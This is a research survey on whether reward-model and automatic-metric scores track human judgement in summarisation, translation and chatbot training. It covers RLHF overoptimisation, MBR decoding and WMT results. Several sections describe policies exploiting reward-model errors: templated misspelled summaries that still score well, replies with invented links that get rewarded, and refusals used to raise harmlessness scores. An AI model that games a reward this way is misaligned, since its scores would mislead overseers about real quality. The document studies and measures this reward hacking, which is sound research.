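| Model that wrote both summaries | Another labeller | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE | Choosing the longer summary |
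|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised, Reddit | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B supervised, Reddit | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B after reinforcement learning, Reddit | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B supervised, news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

The reward model agreed with labellers least often on summaries from the policy after reinforcement learning. Labellers also agreed with each other less on those pairs, so part of the reward model's decline probably reflects harder choices. ROUGE did no better than chance on the same pairs. On news articles, choosing the longer summary matched labellers' preferences nearly as often as the reward model did, with a gap of about four percentage points.

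Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If those rates held, a gain of 5 points would take about 23 times as many comparisons or a model about seven times as large.

### Did people prefer the trained policies?

Stiennon and colleagues also had labellers compare the trained policies' summaries with those written by the Reddit posters, a check that an agreement test cannot replace. Labellers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7B policy won about 70% of its comparisons, according to OpenAI's own account of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later reproduced the improvement with model size, using openly released models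 and code.

Some of the gain came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write close to the maximum allowed. To correct for this, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted labellers' choices from which systems had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted win rate for summaries of equal length. With this correction, the 6.7B policy's win rate fell from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size, so most of the improvement remained, provided that extra length helps every system's summaries about equally, as the regression assumes.

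Ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 also favoured the trained policy. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the Reddit authors. The policy improved most in covering the post's important points. The Reddit summaries are a modest standard, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that people can write better ones.

Without any training on news summaries, the 6.7B policy averaged 5.25 out of 7 on news articles, compared with 4.41 for the supervised model trained on the same Reddit posts. The summaries published with the articles averaged 5.54, but they were much longer, at 314 characters against the policy's 175. OpenAI reports that its policy would score higher than those references at equal length, but this conclusion relies heavily on extrapolation because the two sets of summaries differ so much in length.

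The first three sentences of each article received the highest rating, 6.23. This surprised the researchers, so they read 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred those sentences to the reference summary. In 13 cases the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. ROUGE measures overlap with these references, so a policy trained on it can score higher by repeating their faults.

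### What the reward model recognised

Stiennon and colleagues tested what affected the score by building pairs of summaries in which one was better by design. In some pairs, they swapped the roles of the people described, so a summary might say that the wrong person left a relationship. The 6.7B reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When they shuffled the first three sentences of a text, it scored the original order higher 76% of the time. Such shuffling has little effect on ROUGE because the words stay the same.

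In a harder test, labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labellers chose between the two versions without knowing which was edited. These labellers preferred the edited version 86% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 84% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model and people both favoured it in 89% of cases. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model favoured it in 66% of cases, compared with 76% for people. (The paper's main text puts the reward model's figure at 62.6%.) Training a policy on this score therefore rewards the removal of unnecessary words less than the labellers' own judgements would.

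The 6.7B reward model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time, while the smaller 1.3B model did so 85% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the 1.3B model usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end. The 6.7B model made this mistake in about a quarter of cases. The added question suits the relationship posts that dominated the training data. Such summaries are probably rare in ordinary data, but a policy trained against the reward model can learn to write them.

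### When the score kept rising and the summaries got worse

Stiennon and colleagues tested this risk. They trained a series of policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, so that it could move further from the supervised model. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit posters. The team then compared the labellers' win rate for each policy with the reward model's prediction.

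Light optimisation against the reward model raised both the win rate it predicted and the real win rate, based on people's preferences. As optimisation continued, the predicted win rate kept rising, but the real one levelled off and then fell. With the most optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The paper plots the win rates but does not list them, though it does give some of the KL divergences. Three policies trained against this reward model with penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 had KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. The paper's examples of overoptimised summaries come from a policy with a divergence of 250. One of them, for a post about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" That policy's summaries of other posts follow almost the same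 template, with the same misspellings and a plea for help at the end. They still convey the rough gist of each post, which may be part of why they scored well.

People preferred the final policies' summaries to the ones the Reddit authors wrote. These policies had divergences of 18.0 for the 1.3B model and 14.0 for the 6.7B model. They were trained against later reward models, which had been trained on more than 8,000 extra comparisons between summaries from the policies with divergences of 9.4 and 19.0. A divergence that is safe with one reward model may not be safe with another, and new human choices between a policy's own outputs can correct some of the reward model's errors that the policy has begun to exploit.

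The team ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post, using either ROUGE or one of three reward models to pick the best. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality when their average reward scores were equal, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further to reach that score. On these Reddit posts, at least, a higher reward score meant better summaries over a useful range, but one could not tell from the score alone where that range ended.

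### Which qualities the score captures

A single score for overall preference combines several qualities, and the choice of training pairs can change how much each quality counts. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used comparisons from the Reddit data that had each been judged by several labellers to make four training sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement among labellers, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels and one chosen at random. They trained a 13B reward model on each set and compared its scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows Kendall's τ for each quality, with ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, for comparison. Consistency means factual agreement with the article, and relevance means selecting its important content.

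| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| None (ROUGE-1) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The reward model learned very little from pairs of summaries on which labellers mostly disagreed. Pairs with high agreement were better, but Gooding and Mansoor argue that the summaries in such pairs often differ in obvious ways, so a model trained only on them may learn superficial signs of quality. The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate at predicting held-out human choices, and its scores had the highest correlations with coherence and relevance. However, their correlation with factual consistency was less than half that of the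 high-agreement model's scores. A developer who chose the reward model by pairwise accuracy would have picked one that was poor at ranking summaries by factual consistency.

The exact differences are uncertain. The randomly chosen set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the deliberately mixed one, but its correlation with consistency was 0.69, compared with 0.35 for the mixed set. Some of that gap is probably chance. The correlations were also probably calculated from averages for a small number of systems, because they are much higher than Böhm and colleagues' figures for individual summaries. Gooding and Mansoor then trained a small summariser with each reward model and found that the mixed set gave the best results, but they measured those results with ROUGE and did not have anyone read the summaries.

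### Rewards for faithfulness

Recent work often includes a separate reward for faithfulness, which means that a summary states only what its source supports. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) did this without human labels. For each source text, they generated two similar summaries and scored both with two automatic metrics that take little compute. They kept the pair only if both metrics favoured the same summary, which removed 27% to 37% of pairs. They trained on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the favoured text more likely without a separate reward model.

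AlignScore, a learned metric of factual consistency that was not used in training, rose for all four models on both datasets. On one-sentence news summaries, the oldest and smallest model went from 61.9 to 86.6, while a 7B model based on DeepSeek gained only 0.7 points. Training with just one of the two training metrics sometimes lowered AlignScore for the newer models, which supports the decision to require both to agree.

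The results for overall quality were less favourable. Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT compare summaries from before and after this training, on 500 texts per dataset, and it chose the new ones in 39% to 51% of comparisons. When the alternatives came from models trained on human preferences, it chose the new summaries in only 39% to 43%. But training on human preferences had lowered AlignScore for all three models tested, by 1.2 to 11.8 points.

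ChatGPT's stated reasons were mostly about detail. The new summaries were more general and left out specifics, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. It's hard to tell from these reasons whether the summaries had lost useful information or ChatGPT just favours detail. The study had no human readers, who could have helped settle the question.

In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise conversations using a reward that adds four scores: ROUGE, similarity in meaning, closeness to the reference's length, and adherence to four written principles. Among the principles, faithfulness has 20% of the weight and coverage of key information has 40%. They report clear gains in faithfulness and preference on everyday English chats, with ROUGE scores about level with those of strong earlier systems. However, faithfulness was measured by an automatic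 hallucination detector, and preference was judged by a 72B reward model called WorldPM instead of human readers. Mei and colleagues justify using WorldPM by citing evidence that it is as reliable as human annotators. That evidence would be stronger if it covered summaries from a model trained on this reward.

Automatic judging has also become common on the Reddit posts where OpenAI ran its human comparisons. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses a language model to choose between two summaries on accuracy, coverage and coherence. *SAW* (2026) uses a Gemini model to grade each summary from 1 to 10, with the Reddit author's own summary as a reference. The top grades require a summary to capture all the reference's main points. This is an odd standard, because labellers preferred the 2020 policy's summaries to the authors' about 70% of the time on this dataset. A summary can lose marks for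 sensibly leaving out a detail from a mediocre reference.

LLM judges are still often the best automatic option. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, found that, of the faithfulness measures, they commonly correlated most closely with human judgement. Human labels can improve them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a judge that is given other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by people, before it assesses a new one. It agreed with human annotations substantially better than existing hallucination detectors. The method needs people to annotate several summaries of every article first, so it suits a fixed test set better than a stream of new documents.

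### Long sources and multiple documents

Checking a summary against its source takes a person longer when the source is long, which makes automatic rewards more attractive and their errors harder to notice. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to condense the long histories that AI agents build up as they work. The reward depends on how well hidden blocks of the history can be reconstructed with the summary's help. An LLM judge gives each reconstructed block two marks, one for the share of its content that is correct (precision) and one for the share of the original that it recovers (recall). The reward is then

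reward = average of (precision + recall) − λ × (summary length / maximum length)

where λ sets the cost of length. Without the last term, the policy could raise its score by copying most of the history. This reward measures whether a summary preserves information for later use, which is a narrower aim than pleasing a reader but easier to define.

*SUMONE*'s designers anticipated a flaw in their reward, while *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one that appeared in training. The system writes a short description of a user from several sources. One of the rewards the team tried was based on log probabilities. The policy learned to exploit it, and the descriptions became less accurate and more repetitive. An LLM judge detected the decline, and human annotators verified the judge's scores and reasons. People who check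 a judge's work may be influenced by its reasoning, but they can still catch plain mistakes.

A few recent studies asked people to judge the summaries directly. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025), three doctoral students compared outputs from an 8B model before and after reinforcement learning for faithfulness. They found fewer unsupported claims after training and no loss of quality. Only 30 of the 90 outputs were summaries, and a win rate near 50% from 30 comparisons has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

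*Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) tested selection instead of training. The researchers generated several summaries of each document and picked one by using a factuality metric or by choosing the one most similar to the others. Three crowd workers then ranked the selected summaries alongside the system's usual output and a human-written reference. The summaries that scored highest on FIZZ, one of the factuality metrics, had about the same average rank as the usual output.

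## Do higher reward scores mean better translations?

Researchers have tested selection by score more thoroughly in translation than in summarisation. WMT, the annual conference on machine translation, has run a competition for about 20 years in which people rate translation systems. The 2025 competition drew 36 entries, and the organisers added 24 language models and online translation services. Professional annotators marked errors in the translations for about half of the 30 language pairs, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025). Annotators make mistakes, but the organisers publish the source texts, translations and human ratings, so anyone can compare a metric's scores with those ratings.

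Researchers train metrics such as COMET and MetricX on human ratings from past translation competitions, and other teams use those metrics to select translations or train new systems. When these systems enter the next competition, people rate their translations, so the metrics' scores can be compared with new human ratings, which most fields rarely do.

MetricX and COMET-22 are reference-based metrics, which compare a translation with one that a person wrote. Reference-free metrics, such as MetricX-QE and CometKiwi, use only the source and the translation, an approach called quality estimation (QE). XCOMET, a relative of COMET that also marks suspected errors, works with or without a reference. MetricX and MetricX-QE predict an error penalty from 0 to 25, so lower is better, whereas higher is better for the COMET family.

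### Choosing a translation by its score

A translation system normally produces one translation per text. With greedy decoding, it adds the most probable next token at every step. The alternative is to sample many translations and use a metric to choose one. QE decoding is best-of-n sampling with a reference-free metric.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding makes the same kind of choice with a reference-based metric, even though no human reference exists. The system's own samples take the place of the reference:

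1. The system samples n translations of the text.
2. The metric scores each sample against all the others, treating each of them in turn as if it were a human reference.
3. The software averages these scores for each sample.
4. It outputs the sample with the highest average.

If u(c, y) is the metric's score for translation c with y as the reference, then

chosen translation = the c with the highest average of u(c, y) over the samples y

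Suppose a system produces "the shop is closed today", "the shop is shut today" and "the shop is busy today". The metric scores the first and second at 95 against each other, the first and third at 70, and the second and third at 65. Their average scores are 82.5, 80 and 67.5, so the system outputs "the shop is closed today".

MBR decoding therefore favours the translation that agrees most with the rest. This removes oddities that appear in only one or two samples, but it also reinforces common mistakes. If most of the samples had used "busy", a translation with "busy" would probably have won, regardless of the source text. MBR decoding also takes more computation than QE decoding, because 128 samples require about 16,000 comparisons per text instead of 128 scores.

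### Early successes and blind spots

In the first human evaluations, people preferred translations chosen by MBR or QE decoding to greedy ones (Freitag et al., 2022, 2023; Tomani et al., 2023).

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR decoding to find translation errors that COMET does not detect. Selecting the highest-scoring translation from a large pool reveals errors that are too rare to affect an agreement test. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, and that MBR decoding with COMET selected translations containing them.

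Researchers later noticed that selecting translations with a metric raised scores on that metric more than on others, an effect they call metric bias. They usually addressed it by selecting with one metric and evaluating with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) were the first to check this remedy against human ratings, in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*.

### A second metric shared the first one's errors

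Kovacs and colleagues at Google sampled 128 translations of each text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a language model the company released in 2023. They used each of 17 metrics in turn to choose among the samples, then scored the chosen translations with the other metrics. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs for some of these metrics. The metric chrF works like BLEU but compares characters instead of words.

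| Metric used to choose | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 49.3 | 17.6 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 51.7 | 19.9 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 58.6 | 25.8 |

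Each metric gave its best score to the translations it had chosen, which is true by definition for a reference-free metric. A developer who chose translations with MetricX-QE and checked them with two related metrics, XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi, would also have seen clear, statistically significant improvements on both. But the overlap measures fell sharply. On these figures alone, one could argue that the translations had become much better or much worse.

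The team then tested this with paid human raters, who marked errors in translations for six language pairs (English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English), with 400 source segments in each. They used MQM, which gave each translation a penalty from 0 to 25. Each segment had 11 translations, or 15 for the German and Chinese pairs, including the greedy translation and the human reference. The same rater marked every translation of a segment, so a harsh rater could not put one method at a disadvantage.

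Choosing translations by a single metric's scores did not generally beat greedy decoding. It was significantly worse in four cases: MetricX for Chinese–English, MetricX-QE and IndicCOMET (a version of COMET for Indian languages) for English–Malayalam, and the reference-free version of AfriCOMET (a counterpart for African languages) for English–Swahili. Other learned metrics, such as XCOMET-XXL, gave those same translations significantly higher scores than the greedy ones. These metrics shared many of the first metric's errors, so checking with a second metric did not reveal the problem.

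Combining metrics did improve the translations. The most successful version ranked the 128 samples under each metric separately and chose the sample with the best average rank. It used metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and overlap measures such as BLEU. Raters found its translations significantly better than greedy ones overall, and the best of all the methods in every language pair except English–Hindi.

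### "Out of stock"

In one Chinese source text about a late delivery, the customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the next sentence means "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." The greedy translation was slightly clumsy but correct, and the rater took off one point for fluency.

MBR decoding with MetricX and with XCOMET-XXL chose a smoother sentence, in which the sellers said that "they don't have it in stock yet", although the seller had said nothing about stock. The rater took off 10 points for accuracy and one for fluency, but MetricX predicted a penalty of only 0.26, compared with 0.66 for the correct greedy translation. XCOMET-XXL gave the wrong translation a perfect 1.000 and the correct one 0.999.

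The wrong translation scored well below the greedy one under both CometKiwi (0.70 against 0.83) and COMET-22 (0.68 against 0.74). It ranked near the top under two metrics but poorly under others, so its average rank was mediocre and the combination did not select it. The translation it selected instead was close to the greedy one and lost two points for fluency and none for accuracy.

In the ratings, choosing translations with a single metric generally made them more fluent in languages with plenty of training data, but less accurate in most language pairs. On Chinese user reviews, for example, choosing with MetricX cut the average fluency penalty from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy penalty from 1.23 to 2.36. The total penalty, which also includes errors of style and terminology, rose from 2.28 to 2.93. Choosing with the combination of metrics lowered the total from 2.28 to 2.06.

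Kovacs and colleagues think the older studies found real gains because the systems of the time still wrote awkward sentences, so selecting translations by metric score could make them more fluent. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent. Raters scored them above the human references in all six language pairs, so either the references were poor or Gemini had reached the level of the people who wrote them. Selection could therefore improve fluency less, but it could reduce accuracy as much as before.

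The researchers also suggest a more specific cause. During MBR decoding, MetricX compares a candidate with the other samples, not with the source, so a fluent invention that appears in many samples counts as agreement. This can't be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE and CometKiwi do use the source, and choosing translations with them didn't generally help either. The researchers also checked whether unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, caused the problem, and found no clear effect.

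Greedy decoding may also be harder to beat than it looks. A randomly sampled translation is usually somewhat worse than a greedy one, so selecting among samples with a metric has to make up that difference before it improves on greedy decoding.

### When combining metrics helps

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that combinations work because different metrics overrate different bad translations. The benefit depends on how different the metrics are. If k metrics each have a correlation of r with quality, and each pair of metrics has a correlation of ρ with each other, the average of their standardised scores has a correlation with quality of

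r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Suppose four metrics each correlate with translation quality at r = 0.2, a realistic value for translations of the same sentence. If their errors are independent, the correlation between any two metrics (ρ) is only 0.2², or 0.04, and the average of all four correlates with quality at 0.38. If the metrics mostly make the same errors and ρ is 0.8, the average reaches only 0.22, barely more than one metric alone.

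The study's human ratings include an example of the second case. On Chinese–English, XCOMET-XL had a Kendall's τ of 0.335 with the raters' penalties. Averaging it with two closely related metrics, XCOMET-XXL and COMET-22, raised this to 0.346. The combination that people liked best used several families of metrics, including overlap measures, which work poorly on single translations but have quite different weaknesses. This variety may be part of why the combination worked, although the study wasn't designed to separate the effect of using different kinds of metrics from the effect of using more of them.

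The study is limited because it used one translation system, one rater for each translation, and short segments instead of whole documents. But it is enough to reject the assumption that a second learned metric can replace human readers. Kovacs and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning would have similar problems, because reward models and metrics are trained on similar data.

### The winner on automatic scores

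In August 2025 the WMT organisers released a provisional ranking based on automatic metrics, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They warned that it might favour systems that used MBR decoding or QE to choose their translations, and said that a human ranking would replace it.

Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking for all but one language pair. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, using XCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge to provide the reward. Human raters scored it considerably lower than the best systems. They placed it between 8th and 12th for English into Japanese, and gave it an average of 3.2 out of 100 for English into Egyptian Arabic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the overall winner and was in the top group for 14 language pairs.

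The Tencent system still did well in parts of the human evaluation. It was in the top group for Korean. It was also the best system in the constrained category, which is for smaller models with published weights, and was in that category's top group for ten language pairs.

The results show that the automatic ranking overrated this system, by a wide margin in some languages, but they don't establish that training on a metric caused the gap. Nobody entered a version of the system trained without the metric rewards, and the system differed from its rivals in size, training data and much else. Its Egyptian Arabic score is so low that something must have gone wrong in nearly every text. The system may have written standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. A metric that doesn't distinguish the two would overrate any system that did this, even one never trained on the metric.

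These findings also do not show that the training made the translations worse. Training on a metric can improve a system while raising its score by more than the improvement justifies, and strong results among the smaller models are consistent with that. Distinguishing these possibilities would require human ratings of the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

Another company, Cohere of Canada, has published scores for its system at every stage of training, though they come from the LLM judge GEMBA rather than people. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which Cohere entered in the 2026 competition. Kocmi, the lead author, also helps to organise the competition. The table gives the average score out of 100 over 14 languages on WMT25 texts.

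| Training stage | GEMBA score |
|---|---|
| General instruction following | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuning on translation | 76.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 80.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on an LLM judge's scores | 80.0 |
| Short second round of preference optimisation | 81.8 |

Reinforcement learning was the only stage that brought no overall gain. It improved some scores, especially for accuracy, but made translations worse in a few languages with little training data. The team attributes this to the judge's weakness in those languages, and added the last stage partly to repair the damage. The flaw in the reward was visible in the automatic score, perhaps because it was large or because the evaluation differed from the reward. A judge that is weak in a language may still miss smaller losses. In early versions of the system, human evaluators found the problems with tone, formality and idioms.

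### How well metrics rank strong translations

The ratings from the 2025 competition were also used to test the metrics. Lavie et al., who organised the evaluation task, found that results varied across languages and called this a major remaining challenge. Finding the exact errors in a translation was also difficult, with some entries marking too many passages and others missing real errors. A further task, correcting a translation with as few changes as possible, was hard even for entrants who had quality scores to guide them.

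Metrics have the most trouble telling good translations apart, which is what they are needed for when choosing the best one. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) applied three reference-free scorers to 25,824 translations from 37 systems and seven language pairs, all rated by people in the 2025 competition. The last column covers only the translations that people rated best for each of 1,409 paragraphs.

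| Metric | Pairwise accuracy | Agreement on the ranking of systems (τ) | Correlation with ratings of the best translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 58.3% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 56.6% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| XCOMET-XL | 55.9% | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Each of the three metrics was right in fewer than 60% of pairs. Among the best translations, CometKiwi's scores barely correlated with people's ratings. MetricX's correlation was much higher, but it was calculated across languages. Icelandic and Estonian received the lowest ratings and also MetricX's worst scores, so part of the correlation probably reflects differences between languages rather than between translations of the same text.

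Combining all three metrics gave a τ of 0.26 for the ranking of systems, slightly below MetricX alone. Kovacs and colleagues got a different result with human raters, but they combined many more kinds of metric, and two of the three here were weak. These results suggest that a combination of metrics needs to be tested on the task it will be used for.

A smaller test measured how often a metric picks the best translation in a group. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, randomly drew eight rated Chinese translations for each of 198 English texts from the 2025 competition. Random guessing would pick the best one 12.5% of the time. Six reference-free metrics picked it 14% to 18% of the time, and the results for Russian were similarly poor. Strong LLM judges comparing two translations at a time did clearly better.

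The metrics may have done so badly partly because entrants had already used them. If every team submits the translation that CometKiwi scored highest, all the submissions will have high CometKiwi scores, and the remaining differences will reveal little about quality. The same metrics might do better on raw samples from one untuned system. But competitions, and companies comparing finished products, have to judge text that others may already have optimised for them.

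### Fluent text in the wrong language

Kanojia and colleagues needed good translations because many language pairs in the 2026 competition had no human references. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents, most of them with several prompts, which gave up to 26 candidates per document. They then chose the candidate with the best average rank under MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL.

A language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language, but nine of these were false alarms in which it mistook Indonesian for Malay. Most of the real cases came from three target languages, each with 198 translations. For Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. For Kazakh, 54 were in the wrong language, nearly always Russian. For Armenian, 14 were in the wrong language. Some of the wrong-language translations had the best scores of all the candidates for their document.

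A likely reason is that a reference-free metric is given the source text and the translation, but not the requested language. It scores how fluently and accurately the translation expresses the source, so a good Russian translation scores well even if the reader asked for Kazakh. It may even score higher than a Kazakh translation, because the metric was trained on far more Russian. Both metrics had this flaw, so combining them didn't help.

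MBR decoding didn't solve the problem either. When the team took the three highest-ranked candidates and picked the one most similar to the other two, 87 documents were still in the wrong language. Several models had made the same substitution, which made their translations more similar to each other and so more likely to be picked.

The team's solution was to add the missing information. For each candidate they computed

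adjusted score = z − 3p

where z is how many standard deviations the candidate's MetricX score lies above the average for that document (with the sign reversed, so that higher is better), and p is the identification program's confidence that the language is wrong, or zero if it is right. A translation that is certainly in the wrong language loses three standard deviations. With this penalty, the number of documents flagged fell to zero. Without it, the same procedure chose 162 of them, and the average MetricX score was only about 0.05 points better on its scale of 0 to 25. A developer watching that average would not have noticed whether 162 readers received text in a language they hadn't asked for.

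### People return to the centre of the competition

In earlier years, WMT's organisers used automatic scores to decide which low-ranking systems to leave out of the human evaluation, so a system that the metrics underrated might never reach a human rater. For 2026, they planned a human evaluation of every main entry except any that were obviously broken (WMT, 2026). They also dropped the preliminary automatic ranking and planned to have raters compare translations with each other. To make this feasible, they chose which translations to rate as the evaluation went along.

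The conference took place in Budapest at the end of October 2026. According to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the title of the main competition's report describes the method as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The report on the evaluation task concludes in its title that "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", so a good metric need not be a large commercial model.

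Kanojia and colleagues entered their selected translations as a separate system, so the human ratings covered these too. The candidates for each document included translations by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest commercial models of the time. The selection procedure relied mainly on MetricX and chose one of these in 44% of cases. More than half of the selected translations came from smaller open models, and a 27-billion-parameter translation model from Google supplied more than GPT-5.5.

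People disagreed with many of those choices. When the procedure had kept a translation from one of the two commercial models, its entry did about as well as the strongest systems in the competition. Otherwise, its entry fell as much as 17 points behind them on the 100-point scale. The candidates probably included better translations that the metric had scored lower.

Some of that gap may come from information the metric lacked. Most documents came with a video or screenshot, which the raters used when judging the translation, and each document came with instructions, for example about formality, that the raters expected the translation to follow. MetricX received only the source text and the translation.

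## Do higher reward scores mean better conversations?

Unlike a summary or a translation, a reply in a conversation often has no source text that a reader can check it against. Many different replies to "I feel stuck in my job" could be good, and the best one depends on the user. People also want a chatbot to be helpful, truthful and pleasant, and to avoid dangerous advice. These aims can conflict, and combining them into a single score means deciding how much each one counts. A reply can also affect what the user believes, asks next and does afterwards, but a rater who judges one reply at a time doesn't see these effects.

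### InstructGPT

Only 8.4% of the prompts in the InstructGPT study's reward model data were chat, though the study is usually treated as founding evidence for chatbots. Nearly half of the prompts asked the model to write something. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers. Those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as those labellers agreed with each other.

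Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT had also learned from answers that labellers wrote, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reward model. It beat a model trained only to imitate such answers in 73% of comparisons, which is better evidence that training on the reward score helped. Labellers who had not helped train InstructGPT favoured it about as often, so it had not just learned the tastes of those who had.

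When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first during training. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared more about those. The reward score therefore measured a somewhat different kind of quality from the final evaluation. InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have come from the supplied text (21% against 41%). But when a prompt asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. It also treated a false premise as true when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, offering several theories and attributing some of them to experts.

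### Anthropic's assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) draws its data from conversations between crowdworkers and Anthropic's model. The crowdworkers wrote about anything they liked, saw two replies at each turn and continued from the one they found more helpful and honest. Unlike OpenAI's labellers, they judged answers to their own questions. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

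Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on which reply was better only about 63% of the time. The company told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A reward model that correctly predicts these choices will give higher scores to replies with invented links.

The final reward model was less accurate on better replies. It correctly predicted 74% of choices between replies from the initial model, 70% between replies selected by best-of-n, and 67% between replies from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy was slightly higher on the first turn of a conversation and almost constant after that.

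Reward models trained only on helpfulness were well calibrated on ordinary data, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring reply about as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicted. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. But the models made a few extreme errors. In one test written by the researchers, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply says it doesn't know, and the other gives a fluent explanation that puts the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538). The reward models scored the second reply much higher.

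Reward models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both solved this for the reward model, but some early policies still recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Policies could easily get a high harmlessness score by refusing or deflecting. The data also contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests, because crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

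### Scoring a policy with a second reward model

Bai and colleagues also tested whether policies were exploiting their reward model's errors. They split the human choices in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and scored the policies' responses with the second.

The two reward models' scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave the policy a higher average score than the second did. The gap is a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

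As with translation metrics, the test can miss errors that both scorers share. If crowdworkers in both halves liked broken links, adding links would raise both scores and leave no gap between them. The researchers say the test is inconclusive for this reason.

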